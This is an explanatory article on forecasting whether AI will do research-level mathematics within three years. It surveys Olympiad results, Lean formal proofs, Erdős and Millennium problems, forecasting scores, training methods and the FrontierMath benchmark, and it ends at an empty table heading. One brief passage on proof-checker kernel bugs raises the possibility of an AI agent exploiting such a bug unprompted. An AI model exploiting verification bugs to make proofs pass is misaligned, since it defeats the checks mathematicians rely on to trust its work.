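# Forecasting research-level mathematical ability in AI within three years

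## The question and where it stands in December 2026

Forecasting research-level mathematical ability in AI means estimating how likely AI systems are to do the work of research mathematicians in about three years. Research-level mathematics is the work that professional mathematicians and strong doctoral students do on questions whose answers nobody has published. The AI systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can write long arguments, run code and search the literature. People make these forecasts partly out of interest in mathematics and partly because they see AI's progress in mathematics as a sign of how fast AI as a whole is advancing.

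Many of the forecasts made from 2020 to 2025 have now come due. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, as Scientific American reported. In November an AI-written proof settled the Riemann hypothesis. AI can therefore do at least some research-level mathematics, but we don't yet know how much of a mathematician's job it will be able to do by the end of 2029.

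### Research and contests

Proving theorems is the last stage of mathematical research. Mathematicians first have to choose a question and build the definitions and theories that make it approachable. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) count most of the important parts of modern research among these earlier stages. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional shapes. Perelman could write the proof only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way to describe how they change.

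Contest mathematics leaves out much of the uncertainty of research. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, sets six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, or an average of ninety minutes a problem. Contestants know that each problem has a solution and that school mathematics is enough to find it. A researcher may not know whether a statement is true, whether existing tools can settle it, or whether it is the right statement to work on. The questions in *First Proof* are small pieces of research, with proofs of about five pages or less, and many would not be publishable on their own. Even so, Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and address only a few of them a year.

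AI systems improved quickly at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's system reached silver-medal level in 2024 by solving four of the six problems, and several companies' models reached gold in 2025. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced the first perfect scores by AI systems, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. In 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that success at the Olympiad would carry over to research.

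Two collections of open problems serve as rough yardsticks for research-level mathematical ability. The first is the Erdős problems, questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began gathering them in one list in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine. They vary widely in difficulty, and some had been solved years ago without anyone noticing. AI tools helped reclassify about 100 of them as solved in the months after October 2025, but Scientific American found that most of this help was improved literature search. The second collection, the Millennium Prize Problems, is far more uniform in difficulty. It consists of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime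 numbers are spread.

### Lean and formal proof

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which is slow and lets errors through. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, in a language a computer can read, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. Mathematicians' most used proof assistant is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Its library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

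Until recently people had to translate proofs into this language by hand. Translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

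Lean checks that the code proves the statement as written in the code, which may not be the theorem anyone had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean yields a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement compiles, although a proof of it never would. A reader who saw only the statement could easily miss the error, and some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions.

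Anyone who wants to rely on AI-written Lean code therefore has four things to settle:

- whether the formal statement says what the theorem says
- whether the code compiles
- whether the code proves that statement and not a neighbouring one
- whether the proof is valid

Volunteers verified the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools compared the statement it proved with Mathlib's version, and several independently written programs checked the proof.

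Using several checkers helps guard against bugs in any one of them. Lean relies on a small trusted component, the kernel, and during 2026 a short spike of bugs turned up in the kernel and in rival checkers as AI models became good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes how this led to a checker with a formal proof of its own soundness. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

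### Four thresholds

"Will AI do research-level mathematics?" has no single answer, because it leaves too much unspecified. The Fields medallist Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes the claim out as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and each way of filling the blanks gives a different forecast. Four fillings cover most of what people argue about:

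1. AI is a useful assistant to research mathematicians.
2. AI solves open problems that people pose.
3. AI is the autonomous author of papers fit for a top journal, where "autonomous" means that nobody gives mathematical guidance after setting the task.
4. AI rivals leading mathematicians across the whole subject, including in choosing questions and building theories.

AI crossed the first threshold in 2025. That October, Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to try to prove that a well-known optimization method from 1983 always settles on the right answer. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes his work on the question, which had been open for 42 years. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but the steps before the error were often correct and sometimes useful. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the good parts and fed them back. This produced a proof of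 a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result took a few more days. The proof depended on Ryu catching the errors, so this counts only as assistance.

The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example of the second threshold. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Eight days later, 听雨 (2026) reported in *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证* that researchers at MIT and the University of Waterloo had verified a 76,000-line version with six different checkers.

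AI can cross this threshold and still fail on problems people give it. Bloom picked the 68 hardest and most interesting of 652 open Erdős problems for a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

Those two solutions are also mixed evidence on the third threshold. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, Bloom chose only problems whose solution by a human would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra solved its two without guidance, but it wrote Lean code, not the paper a journal would require. The Riemann proof also lacks a paper. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge published only a four-page note and the code.

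The mathematics that AI systems write for human readers is uneven in quality. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) put ten solved but unpublished questions to four AI systems and had expert referees grade the answers as a journal would. Seven questions received at least one passing answer, and a few answers were close to publishable. The referees complained that some proofs spent too long on routine steps and too little on the hard ones. Several solutions to one problem reused phrasing from the question-setter's earlier paper, in places line by line, without citing it. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Only three have since been retracted, over a sign error, but by mid-November many of the others had not been through all the checks that Buzzard lists on Xena. By Tao's standard, authors should not publish a result, even one with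 a formal proof, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. The fairest verdict on the third threshold seems to be "reached in part", and how large a part depends on how much weight one gives to exposition.

The fourth threshold is open, and nobody has a good way to measure progress towards it. In June 2026 Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Tao considers theory building at least as significant as problem solving. The nearest thing to an example comes from an October 2025 story, also in Quanta Magazine. Five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and gradually improves computer programs, to look for large values of a certain quantity attached to shuffles of a deck of cards. Its program contained a high-dimensional cube, a strikingly regular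 structure that nobody had asked for and that specialists had overlooked for 50 years. But it was the mathematicians who read the code, noticed the cube and saw that it mattered, which is a large part of what the fourth threshold demands.

### Why three years is an awkward horizon

A forecaster looking a few months ahead can more or less assume that current AI systems will still be in use. Over three years, they will be replaced several times. After the 1983 problem was solved, Ryu guessed that another year would bring "two or three model releases", a rate that would give six to nine in three years. That rate looks low for 2026. *First Proof* began its trials with GPT-5.1 Pro and moved to GPT-5.2 Pro when that came out. The second batch, in May, used GPT-5.5 Pro, and by October researchers were testing GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models.

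When improvement compounds, a small error in the assumed rate grows into a large one. A measure of ability that doubles every six months would rise 64-fold in three years, while one that doubles every four months would rise 512-fold. A two-month error in the doubling time therefore puts the forecast off by a factor of eight after three years, compared with a factor of two after one year. It also changes when a threshold is reached, since a 64-fold gain takes 36 months at the slower rate and 24 at the faster one. This can determine whether a forecaster expects the threshold to fall inside the three-year window.

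Expert statements about what AI cannot yet do are also an unsafe starting point. In July 2026 Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI was not yet capable of a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. On 10 August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which still produced a strong partial result by raising the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof, and Scientific American judged the problem "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof of the hypothesis came out fifteen weeks later. None of these statements was a forecast, and Anthropic's covered only one set of techniques, but as descriptions of the present they were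 out of date within months.

### Probabilities, base rates and scores

Given this much uncertainty, a yes-or-no forecast is not very useful. A probability forecast gives the probability of an event by a certain date, such as a 10% chance that someone solves a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026.

The forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it came true. The outcome can depend more on these rules than on the mathematics. For example, the forecast "AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026" has come true if the rules require a proof that Lean accepts. If they require recognition by the Clay Institute, it had not yet come true in late November, because the proof still lacked both that recognition and a full written exposition, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). If they require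 that the AI worked without mathematical guidance, the answer depends on what Alpöge contributed.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. By the end of 2023, mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in about 23 years. At that pace, the chance of another solution within three years is about 12%, which a cautious forecaster might well have rounded to 10%. But only people were working on the problems during those 23 years, so this estimate doesn't account for attempts by AI.

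More recent data help, but the answer then depends on which events count as similar. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from new mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI's models. The models offered a proof or a counterexample for 125, and 84% of those survived a review by another copy of the model, so a little over half of the conjectures got an answer that passed that review. The best rate on Bloom's 68 hard problems was 3%. Both figures describe AI systems working on open problems in the second half of 2026. A conjecture from a new paper may be one that nobody has tried hard to settle, and some of the counterexamples exploited careless wording, such as the omission of a condition that the mathematicians who posed the conjecture had taken for granted.

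Once the date has passed, the Brier score measures the forecast's error. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who gave 10% to a Millennium solution by the end of 2026 scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. If no solution had come, the score would have been (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

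Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so moving a forecast above or below *q* worsens the expected score.

One bad score proves little, though. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of many unrelated events, one in ten of which happen, will occasionally score 0.81 but will average 0.09, which is the best anyone can do on events of that kind. Outcomes in AI and mathematics, however, are related. If models improve faster than people expected, low probabilities on Olympiad medals, Erdős problems and Millennium problems will all score badly together, so thirty bad scores may reflect the single mistake of underestimating how fast models would improve.

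## What research mathematics demands, and how AI systems acquire it

How fast AI improves at mathematics depends partly on what the work requires and how AI systems learn to do it. Mathematical research requires at least eight abilities. An AI system with a modest level of each is a useful assistant, but it would need much more of them to rival a strong doctoral student or a professor.

| Ability | A useful assistant can | A rival to a strong researcher can |
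|---|---|---|
| Knowing the literature | find a known result from a rough description | see that a result from another field bears on the problem |
| Finding a proof idea | suggest standard approaches | find an approach that specialists missed |
| Sustaining a long argument | fill in a lemma of a page or two | run a project for months and keep track of what has failed |
| Detecting its own errors | make mistakes that an expert can spot quickly | deliver proofs that others can build on |
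| Formalizing | translate a finished lemma into Lean | write definitions in Lean that later projects can reuse |
| Choosing questions | offer variations on a question | pick questions whose answers matter to other mathematicians |
| Inventing definitions and theories | work with existing definitions | introduce a concept that makes hard problems easier |
| Explaining | write a readable proof | show where the difficulty lies and how the result fits the field |

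A doctoral student's supervisor often picks the question, so a system could match a good student without being able to choose questions or build theories, both of which a professor has to do.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI systems are furthest ahead of people in their knowledge of the literature. The mathematicians in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* most often mention using AI to learn techniques from areas they don't know. One graduate student used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether any of it would help, and AI now points him to the parts he needs. This breadth also helps AI systems that work alone. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He notes in *Calabi-Yau at 50*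 (2026) that the model applied methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems seldom used.

Very new mathematics is harder for AI systems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave Epoch AI the example of a new kind of space that Peter Scholze was developing. Speaking before the results of summer 2026, Litt said models could look up the paper but couldn't then play with examples until the space felt familiar, as a person would.

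AI systems can find proof ideas that experts judge to be new. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, describe a good example. The Grothendieck constant measures how far an easy approximation to a certain hard optimization problem can overshoot the true answer, and mathematicians knew only that it lay between about 1.677 and 1.782. The seven researchers ran publicly available models on the problem from 16 June to 24 July 2026. To raise the lower figure, the system had to show that no method in a large class could do better than a certain limit. It had managed this for simple methods but not for mixtures of them. Then it found the right kind of statement to prove. Two numbers, *b*₁ and *b*₃, partly describe how each method performs, and the system proposed that every method satisfies

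*b*₃ ≥ 2*b*₁ − 11/6.

Mixing two methods averages both sides of this inequality, so if both methods satisfy it, any mixture of them does too. Earlier attempts relied on quantities that don't average this way. The proof raised the lower bound to 6π/11, or about 1.714, after four decades in which it had hardly changed.

The length of proofs AI can write grew very quickly in 2026. In May, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) put the limit at three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expected ten-page proofs soon but said that a hundred pages was beyond the models for now. In August, Anthropic's Claude settled an old question about the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of about 120 pages, then translated the whole proof into Lean.

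AI systems can lose track of their own results during a project that lasts several weeks. The system that worked on the Grothendieck constant produced far more mathematics than a model can take in at once, so it kept a summary and rewrote it as it went. In session 4 it built a fast program for estimating bounds and noted that the estimates were safe only for exploration. Later summaries left out this warning, and by session 44 the system was recording one of the estimates as a new best bound. The summaries had also left out a criterion, proved in session 8, that would have exposed the mistake, and the false record stood for 25 days.

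Language models that check proofs without a proof assistant still miss many errors and report some that don't exist, according to Castelvecchi. The proof assistant Lean solves this problem for any proof that can be written in it, but until recently that was a severe restriction. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) complained that he couldn't even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him. Mathlib then had about 2 million lines and was growing more slowly than mathematics itself, so he thought formalization would never catch up unless AI took over much of the work. A year later, Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was more than six times as long as Mathlib had been.

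A formal proof can compile without being what other mathematicians want. Jeremy Avigad's *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how a group of mostly young researchers spent almost two years preparing a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions. The company Math Inc. then finished it with an AI agent, without telling them. Nobody had doubted the theorem, and Avigad calls the formalization by itself "close to worthless". The group wanted to understand the result better and build definitions for future work, but AI-written proofs tend to be long-winded and serve only the task at hand.

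AI systems are weaker at choosing what to work on, even within a project. Before its breakthrough, the Grothendieck system tried six ways to improve the upper bound, and all six failed for the same reason. It noted this and began a seventh attempt. The researchers then told it to try proving that the obstacle was unavoidable, which began the work on the lower bound. They supplied no new mathematics, and the instructions at the start of the run had already mentioned this approach. They gave about 40 such directives over the whole run. The system used GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken, so this weakness may already be smaller.

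There is less to report on new questions and theories. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues proposed the "Birch Test" for AI discoveries, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. A discovery passes if AI made it without human steering, it is concrete enough to state as a conjecture, and it is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. In autumn 2026 He wrote that no major conjecture had passed. Murmurations, a pattern in number theory that He and three colleagues found with the help of machine learning, came close. Number theorists are still working on the pattern, but it did not pass because people steered the discovery.

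AI explanations are fluent but leave out things readers need. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compared AI and human texts about the same problems. The AI texts emphasized settling the problem and connecting fields more, while the human papers recorded more about procedures, limits and openings for further research. Tao observes that in a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, and therefore where the reader should slow down. AI polish can remove these signs and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

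### Filling in Tao's blanks

With abilities this uneven, the claim that AI can do research mathematics means little until someone fills in the blanks of the template that Tao calls the AI Capability Conjecture. Here are three versions, all of them true of 2026:

- For tens to hundreds of dollars a problem, and with no human help, at least one of four AI systems could give a passing answer to seven of the ten questions in the second *First Proof* batch.
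- For $300 a problem, and with no human help, the best of five AI systems could solve two of Bloom's 68 hard Erdős problems.
- For about $5,400, and with about 40 directives from experts over five and a half weeks, publicly available models could improve a bound that had hardly moved in four decades.

Cost and success rate have to be considered together. If the best system in the second version used its full budget on every problem, it spent $20,400 to get two solutions, or $10,200 each. That is inexpensive compared with roughly $100,000 for a human-written paper in a top journal, the cost used in the terms of Litt's bet about AI-written papers. A 3% success rate is therefore tolerable if a computer can pick out the two correct answers, as Lean did here, but much less so if experts have to read 68 plausible proofs to find them.

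The success rate also depends on the standard used. Success by at least one of four systems is a more generous standard than success by a single system. Tao warns that most public evidence comes from announcements, which report successes but not failures, and often omit the number of attempts and the amount of human preparation. Without the number of attempts, an announced proof could reflect a success rate of one in two or one in a thousand.

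Whether a claim is true can depend on human supervision. Without the directives, the third version might well fail, since the system was about to spend more time on a search that had stalled. The figure of 40 understates the human contribution, because the researchers also supplied the starting framework and suggested directions for both bounds.

How well AI did used to depend heavily on the field of mathematics. Litt told Epoch AI that models were strong on inequalities and optimization, where they could explore a question by writing code, and weak in algebraic geometry, where there is often no useful code to write. By autumn 2026, Yang-Hui He saw no pattern in the kinds of problems AI solved. Most had come from combinatorics and number theory, but he attributed this to which mathematicians were submitting problems and which fields had convenient lists of them.

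### How AI systems learn mathematics

A language model is first trained to predict text. As Williamson (2026) explains in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the model takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it assigned probability *p* to the actual next token, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error over an enormous amount of text.

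Learning to predict text can teach a model mathematics as well as phrasing. Williamson takes a page from a geometry textbook and hides one symbol in a proof. A mathematician can tell from the sentence that the symbol stands for a point, but must follow the geometry to know which one. A model that predicts such symbols well must have learned some of the geometry too.

A model's average error falls predictably as developers add parameters, text and computing power. Forecasters would like to use this pattern to predict what models will be able to do, but Williamson cautions that the link between a model's error and the questions it can answer is still poorly understood.

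After this stage, a model imitates its sources, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards then trains it to produce correct work. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer or proof, and training makes the model more likely to write attempts like those that passed. Earlier methods relied on people to rate the answers, which was slower and rewarded answers that merely looked good.

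One widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Two are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.6. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the right attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve sometimes, and harder ones as it improves.

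A system that uses Lean to check its proofs can practise without human solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by repeatedly trying to prove statements. It searches for a proof of each statement and of its negation at the same time, so it can also succeed on a false statement by disproving it. Kontorovich tried it in 2025 on a small claim about the Riemann zeta function. AlphaProof had trained only on Olympiad-style problems, which never involve this kind of mathematics. It still found a proof that Lean accepted, though even an expert could barely follow it.

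Developers also let models work for longer on each question. A model can write many pages before it answers, so it can test a special case, drop an approach and try another. It can also use other software for calculations. Yang-Hui He gives the example of finding the seventh digit of 23/145. Three years ago ChatGPT would have guessed, with about a one-in-ten chance of being right, and now it runs a program.

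The latest systems combine several models, or several copies of one. One agent writes a proof, another looks for mistakes, and a third checks the second's verdict. In the Grothendieck project, a reasoning model planned the work, a coding agent ran the computations, and up to five sessions pursued different strategies at once.

Checking along the way matters more as proofs get longer. Kontorovich imagines a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 of them without an error is about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). He takes this as a reason to want formal proof. If Lean flags each bad step at once and the model retries it, completing all 1,000 steps takes about 1,010 attempts on average (1,000/0.99). This works only if the plan is sound, because retrying can't prove a false lemma.

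The broad outline of how AI systems acquire mathematical ability is public, but companies keep much of the detail secret. Williamson adds that researchers have little understanding of why the models perform as well as they do. The outline can explain why progress was possible, but forecasters can't derive a rate of progress from it.

### Reasons to expect speed

Mathematics suits this kind of training better than most sciences. A computer can check formal proofs, the supply of practice problems is unlimited, and no physical experiments or instruments are needed. These were good reasons to expect the fast progress that followed. Avigad observed in March 2026 that AI had gone from almost no ability to prove theorems to producing research-level proofs in less than four years.

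Money also played a large part. In a later essay, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) says that companies have spent billions of dollars on getting language models to prove theorems. He estimates this is orders of magnitude more than anyone has spent on other uses of AI in mathematics, such as finding patterns in data or searching for interesting objects. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gap between proving theorems and building theories comes from the tasks themselves and how much comes from where companies spent their money, which could change within three years.

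Low-effort checking has also been less complete than people hoped. Kontorovich imagined an AI that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He wouldn't rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 to find the bad one, and he would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs. OpenAI's release of its 722 papers in October 2026 raised a similar problem, because not all of them had Lean proofs. Three have been retracted so far, or 0.4%, which is lower than the 1% error rate in his example, but mathematicians still had weeks of checking to do.

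### Reasons to expect delay

The reasons for expecting delay have held up to varying degrees. Several come from interviews Epoch AI held with the Fields medallists Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds and the Olympiad expert Evan Chen, around the time of OpenAI's 2024 model o1.

The shortage of material to learn from in specialized fields has been a weaker obstacle than Chen and Tao feared. Tao said that for many research topics, only about a dozen papers are relevant. But AI systems have solved problems in many fields, partly by using methods from other fields, and AlphaProof's work on the zeta function suggests that some proving skill carries over to subjects outside a system's training.

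Tao also pointed out that mathematicians publish their best proofs and leave out the attempts that failed. Students learn from trying bad ideas and hearing what was wrong with them, and models had little of this experience. Reinforcement learning provides some, since a model in training produces and learns from its own failures, but mostly on problems with a clear end. The Grothendieck system could recover from a failed lemma, yet it didn't identify what six failed approaches had in common. Li and colleagues attribute this to the missing records of failed attempts. They suspect that the lost warnings have the same cause, because each time the system rewrote its notes, the notes became more like a finished paper, which states results and omits doubts. This is a plausible explanation of what happened in one project, but they haven't tested it.

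Litt thought the main obstacle was length. No model could do a task that takes a person six months, and he didn't think mathematics was special in this respect. Length does make training harder. If a model completes a project once in 1,000 tries, there is a 99.2% chance that a batch of eight attempts contains no success, in which case the model learns nothing from it. Each attempt at a long project also takes far more computation than an attempt at a contest problem. Even so, AI systems were writing very long proofs by the second half of 2026, probably in part because a proof divides into lemmas that a computer can check separately. A research programme is harder to divide, because it may take months to find out whether an early decision was a good one.

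Of the reasons to expect delay, the lack of a training reward for mathematical taste has held up best. Programs can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a definition is worth having. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which reports AI-guided proofs about abstract spaces, predicts that distinguishing significant results from correct but dull ones may become a defining skill of human mathematicians.

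Some mathematicians doubt that this will last. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects AI to be as creative as the most creative living mathematicians "pretty soon", and probably more so. Yang-Hui He is neutral, but he notes that solving open problems already takes creativity and sees no reason why many such steps couldn't add up to a new field. Borcherds remembers strong chess players telling him that computers would soon stop improving because they didn't understand the game. The chess comparison is weaker for theories than for proofs, since every chess game ends with a result that a computer can read. The best evidence for delay is that no AI system has yet produced an important theory, but that evidence is also limited because companies have put much less effort into theories than into proofs.

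### Graduate students and substitute skills

Mathematicians often compare AI to a student. In September 2024 Tao tested o1 and found that it could reach a correct solution with a lot of hints but did not generate the key ideas. He said that working with it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (Willison, 2024), and thought one or two more rounds of improvement might produce a competent one. Nicholson (2026) reported for OpenAI, in *Terence Tao*, that by March 2026 Tao was calling the current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics.

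Two months later Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, described the model doing PhD-level research with no serious mathematical input from him. The model substantially improved a known bound in number theory in under two hours. Gowers said the result would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Logic Matters, *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026). One of the junior researchers involved called the key idea "completely original", according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*.

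Such comparisons are useful for judging a single piece of work but less useful for forecasting, because they suggest that AI will develop as a person does, becoming a good student first and a good professor later. Litt had expected something similar, that a model able to write one paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, would be able to write any *Annals* paper. In August 2026 he explained in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* why he had changed his mind. Models had picked up some of the missing abilities more easily than he expected, and others had turned out to be unnecessary. Models still lacked many human skills, but they could compensate because they were so far beyond people in other ways.

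In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, Litt explained why models could do well on hard test questions without being good researchers. A person trying to prove a theorem often has to realize that some intermediate fact might be true, then prove it or find it in the literature, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has absorbed the literature may simply recall the fact. The same advantage can also help a model succeed at real research, provided that the facts it needs are already published.

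Making many attempts is another substitute for insight. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 300 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and Litt noticed that even models from different companies tend to solve the same problems, so the true gain is smaller. It can still replace a good deal of insight when Lean can identify the attempt that worked.

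AI systems therefore don't necessarily need the abilities that mathematicians use. They may be able to get the same result another way, a possibility that many sceptical forecasters overlooked when they reasoned that models would fail at research until they acquired the human skills they lacked. A forecaster has to ask whether a substitute exists for each task. One clearly exists for proofs, but it is less clear that one exists for choosing questions, because nothing like Lean can pick the best of 300 conjectures. Chen thought that models would be very good at proposing conjectures, since they can compare distant fields while people depend on chance conversations at conferences, but so far the Birch Test has no clear winner.

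Substitution can also make forecasters too optimistic. Mathematicians can reasonably assume that a person who writes an outstanding paper could also explain the subject to a student, judge a related paper and suggest what to try next. They can't assume this about a model that reached the same theorem by recall and repeated attempts. In August Litt still described models' high-quality work as "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

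## Extrapolating benchmark scores and task lengths

Forecasters can extend the trend in models' past performance without knowing which abilities future models will acquire. They choose a measure (such as a benchmark score), a curve to extend it with, and a level that stands for the ability they care about. For example, someone might draw a straight line through past scores and conclude that AI will do research-level mathematics from the date the line reaches 90%. This forecast could be wrong because scores don't follow the line, or because scoring 90% takes much less than research ability.

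### MATH and the Olympiad

The MATH benchmark, published in 2021, contains 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best models at first solved about 7% of them, according to Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) in *RIEMANN-BENCH*. That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped create MATH, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score a year later. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, a level they hadn't expected models to pass until about 2025. The forecasters had hardly any earlier MATH scores to extrapolate from, so they mostly guessed the rate of improvement. Models now score over 90%, and the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the best ones.

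Linear extrapolation accurately predicted AI scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, one short of a gold medal, and 35 in 2025. Extending the line gives 42 in 2026, which is what the two Chinese systems scored. But a line can always be fitted to two points, and these two came from different tests. In 2024, people translated the problems into formal language, and the system took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, the model worked from the ordinary text within the contestants' time limit, so the seven-point gain understates the improvement. Now that systems have achieved a perfect score, forecasters can use further Olympiad results only to track how much it costs to match that score.

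### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a much harder test, in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, covering most branches of the subject. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate level to early research. It also had 50 in Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025 and describes as research-level.

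A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that gives its answer, usually a whole number or an exact expression. The answer is either right or wrong and needs no proof, so the problem writers looked for answers that would be hard to guess. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) puts the chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics at under 1%. It also quotes Tao's early view that, without an expert in the field, the only way to solve such problems in the near term would be something like a graduate student working with AI and algebra software.

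Epoch publishes only twelve FrontierMath problems so that models can't learn the answers from the web, but this also means outsiders can't judge how hard the rest are. In the early 2025 discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one writer said they would rather have seen Olympiad scores than scores on a benchmark nobody could inspect.

FrontierMath also involved a conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to many of the problems and solutions, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. OpenAI's models don't seem to have benefited from this access, judging by their scores on the other 20, which Epoch held back. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, as Epoch reported in January 2026 in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two months later, GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI hadn't seen,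 by 55% to 25%. On Tiers 1 to 3 it did worse on the problems whose solutions Epoch had held back, by 42% to 52%, but neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

The table gives the best scores from launch to September 2026.

| Date | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
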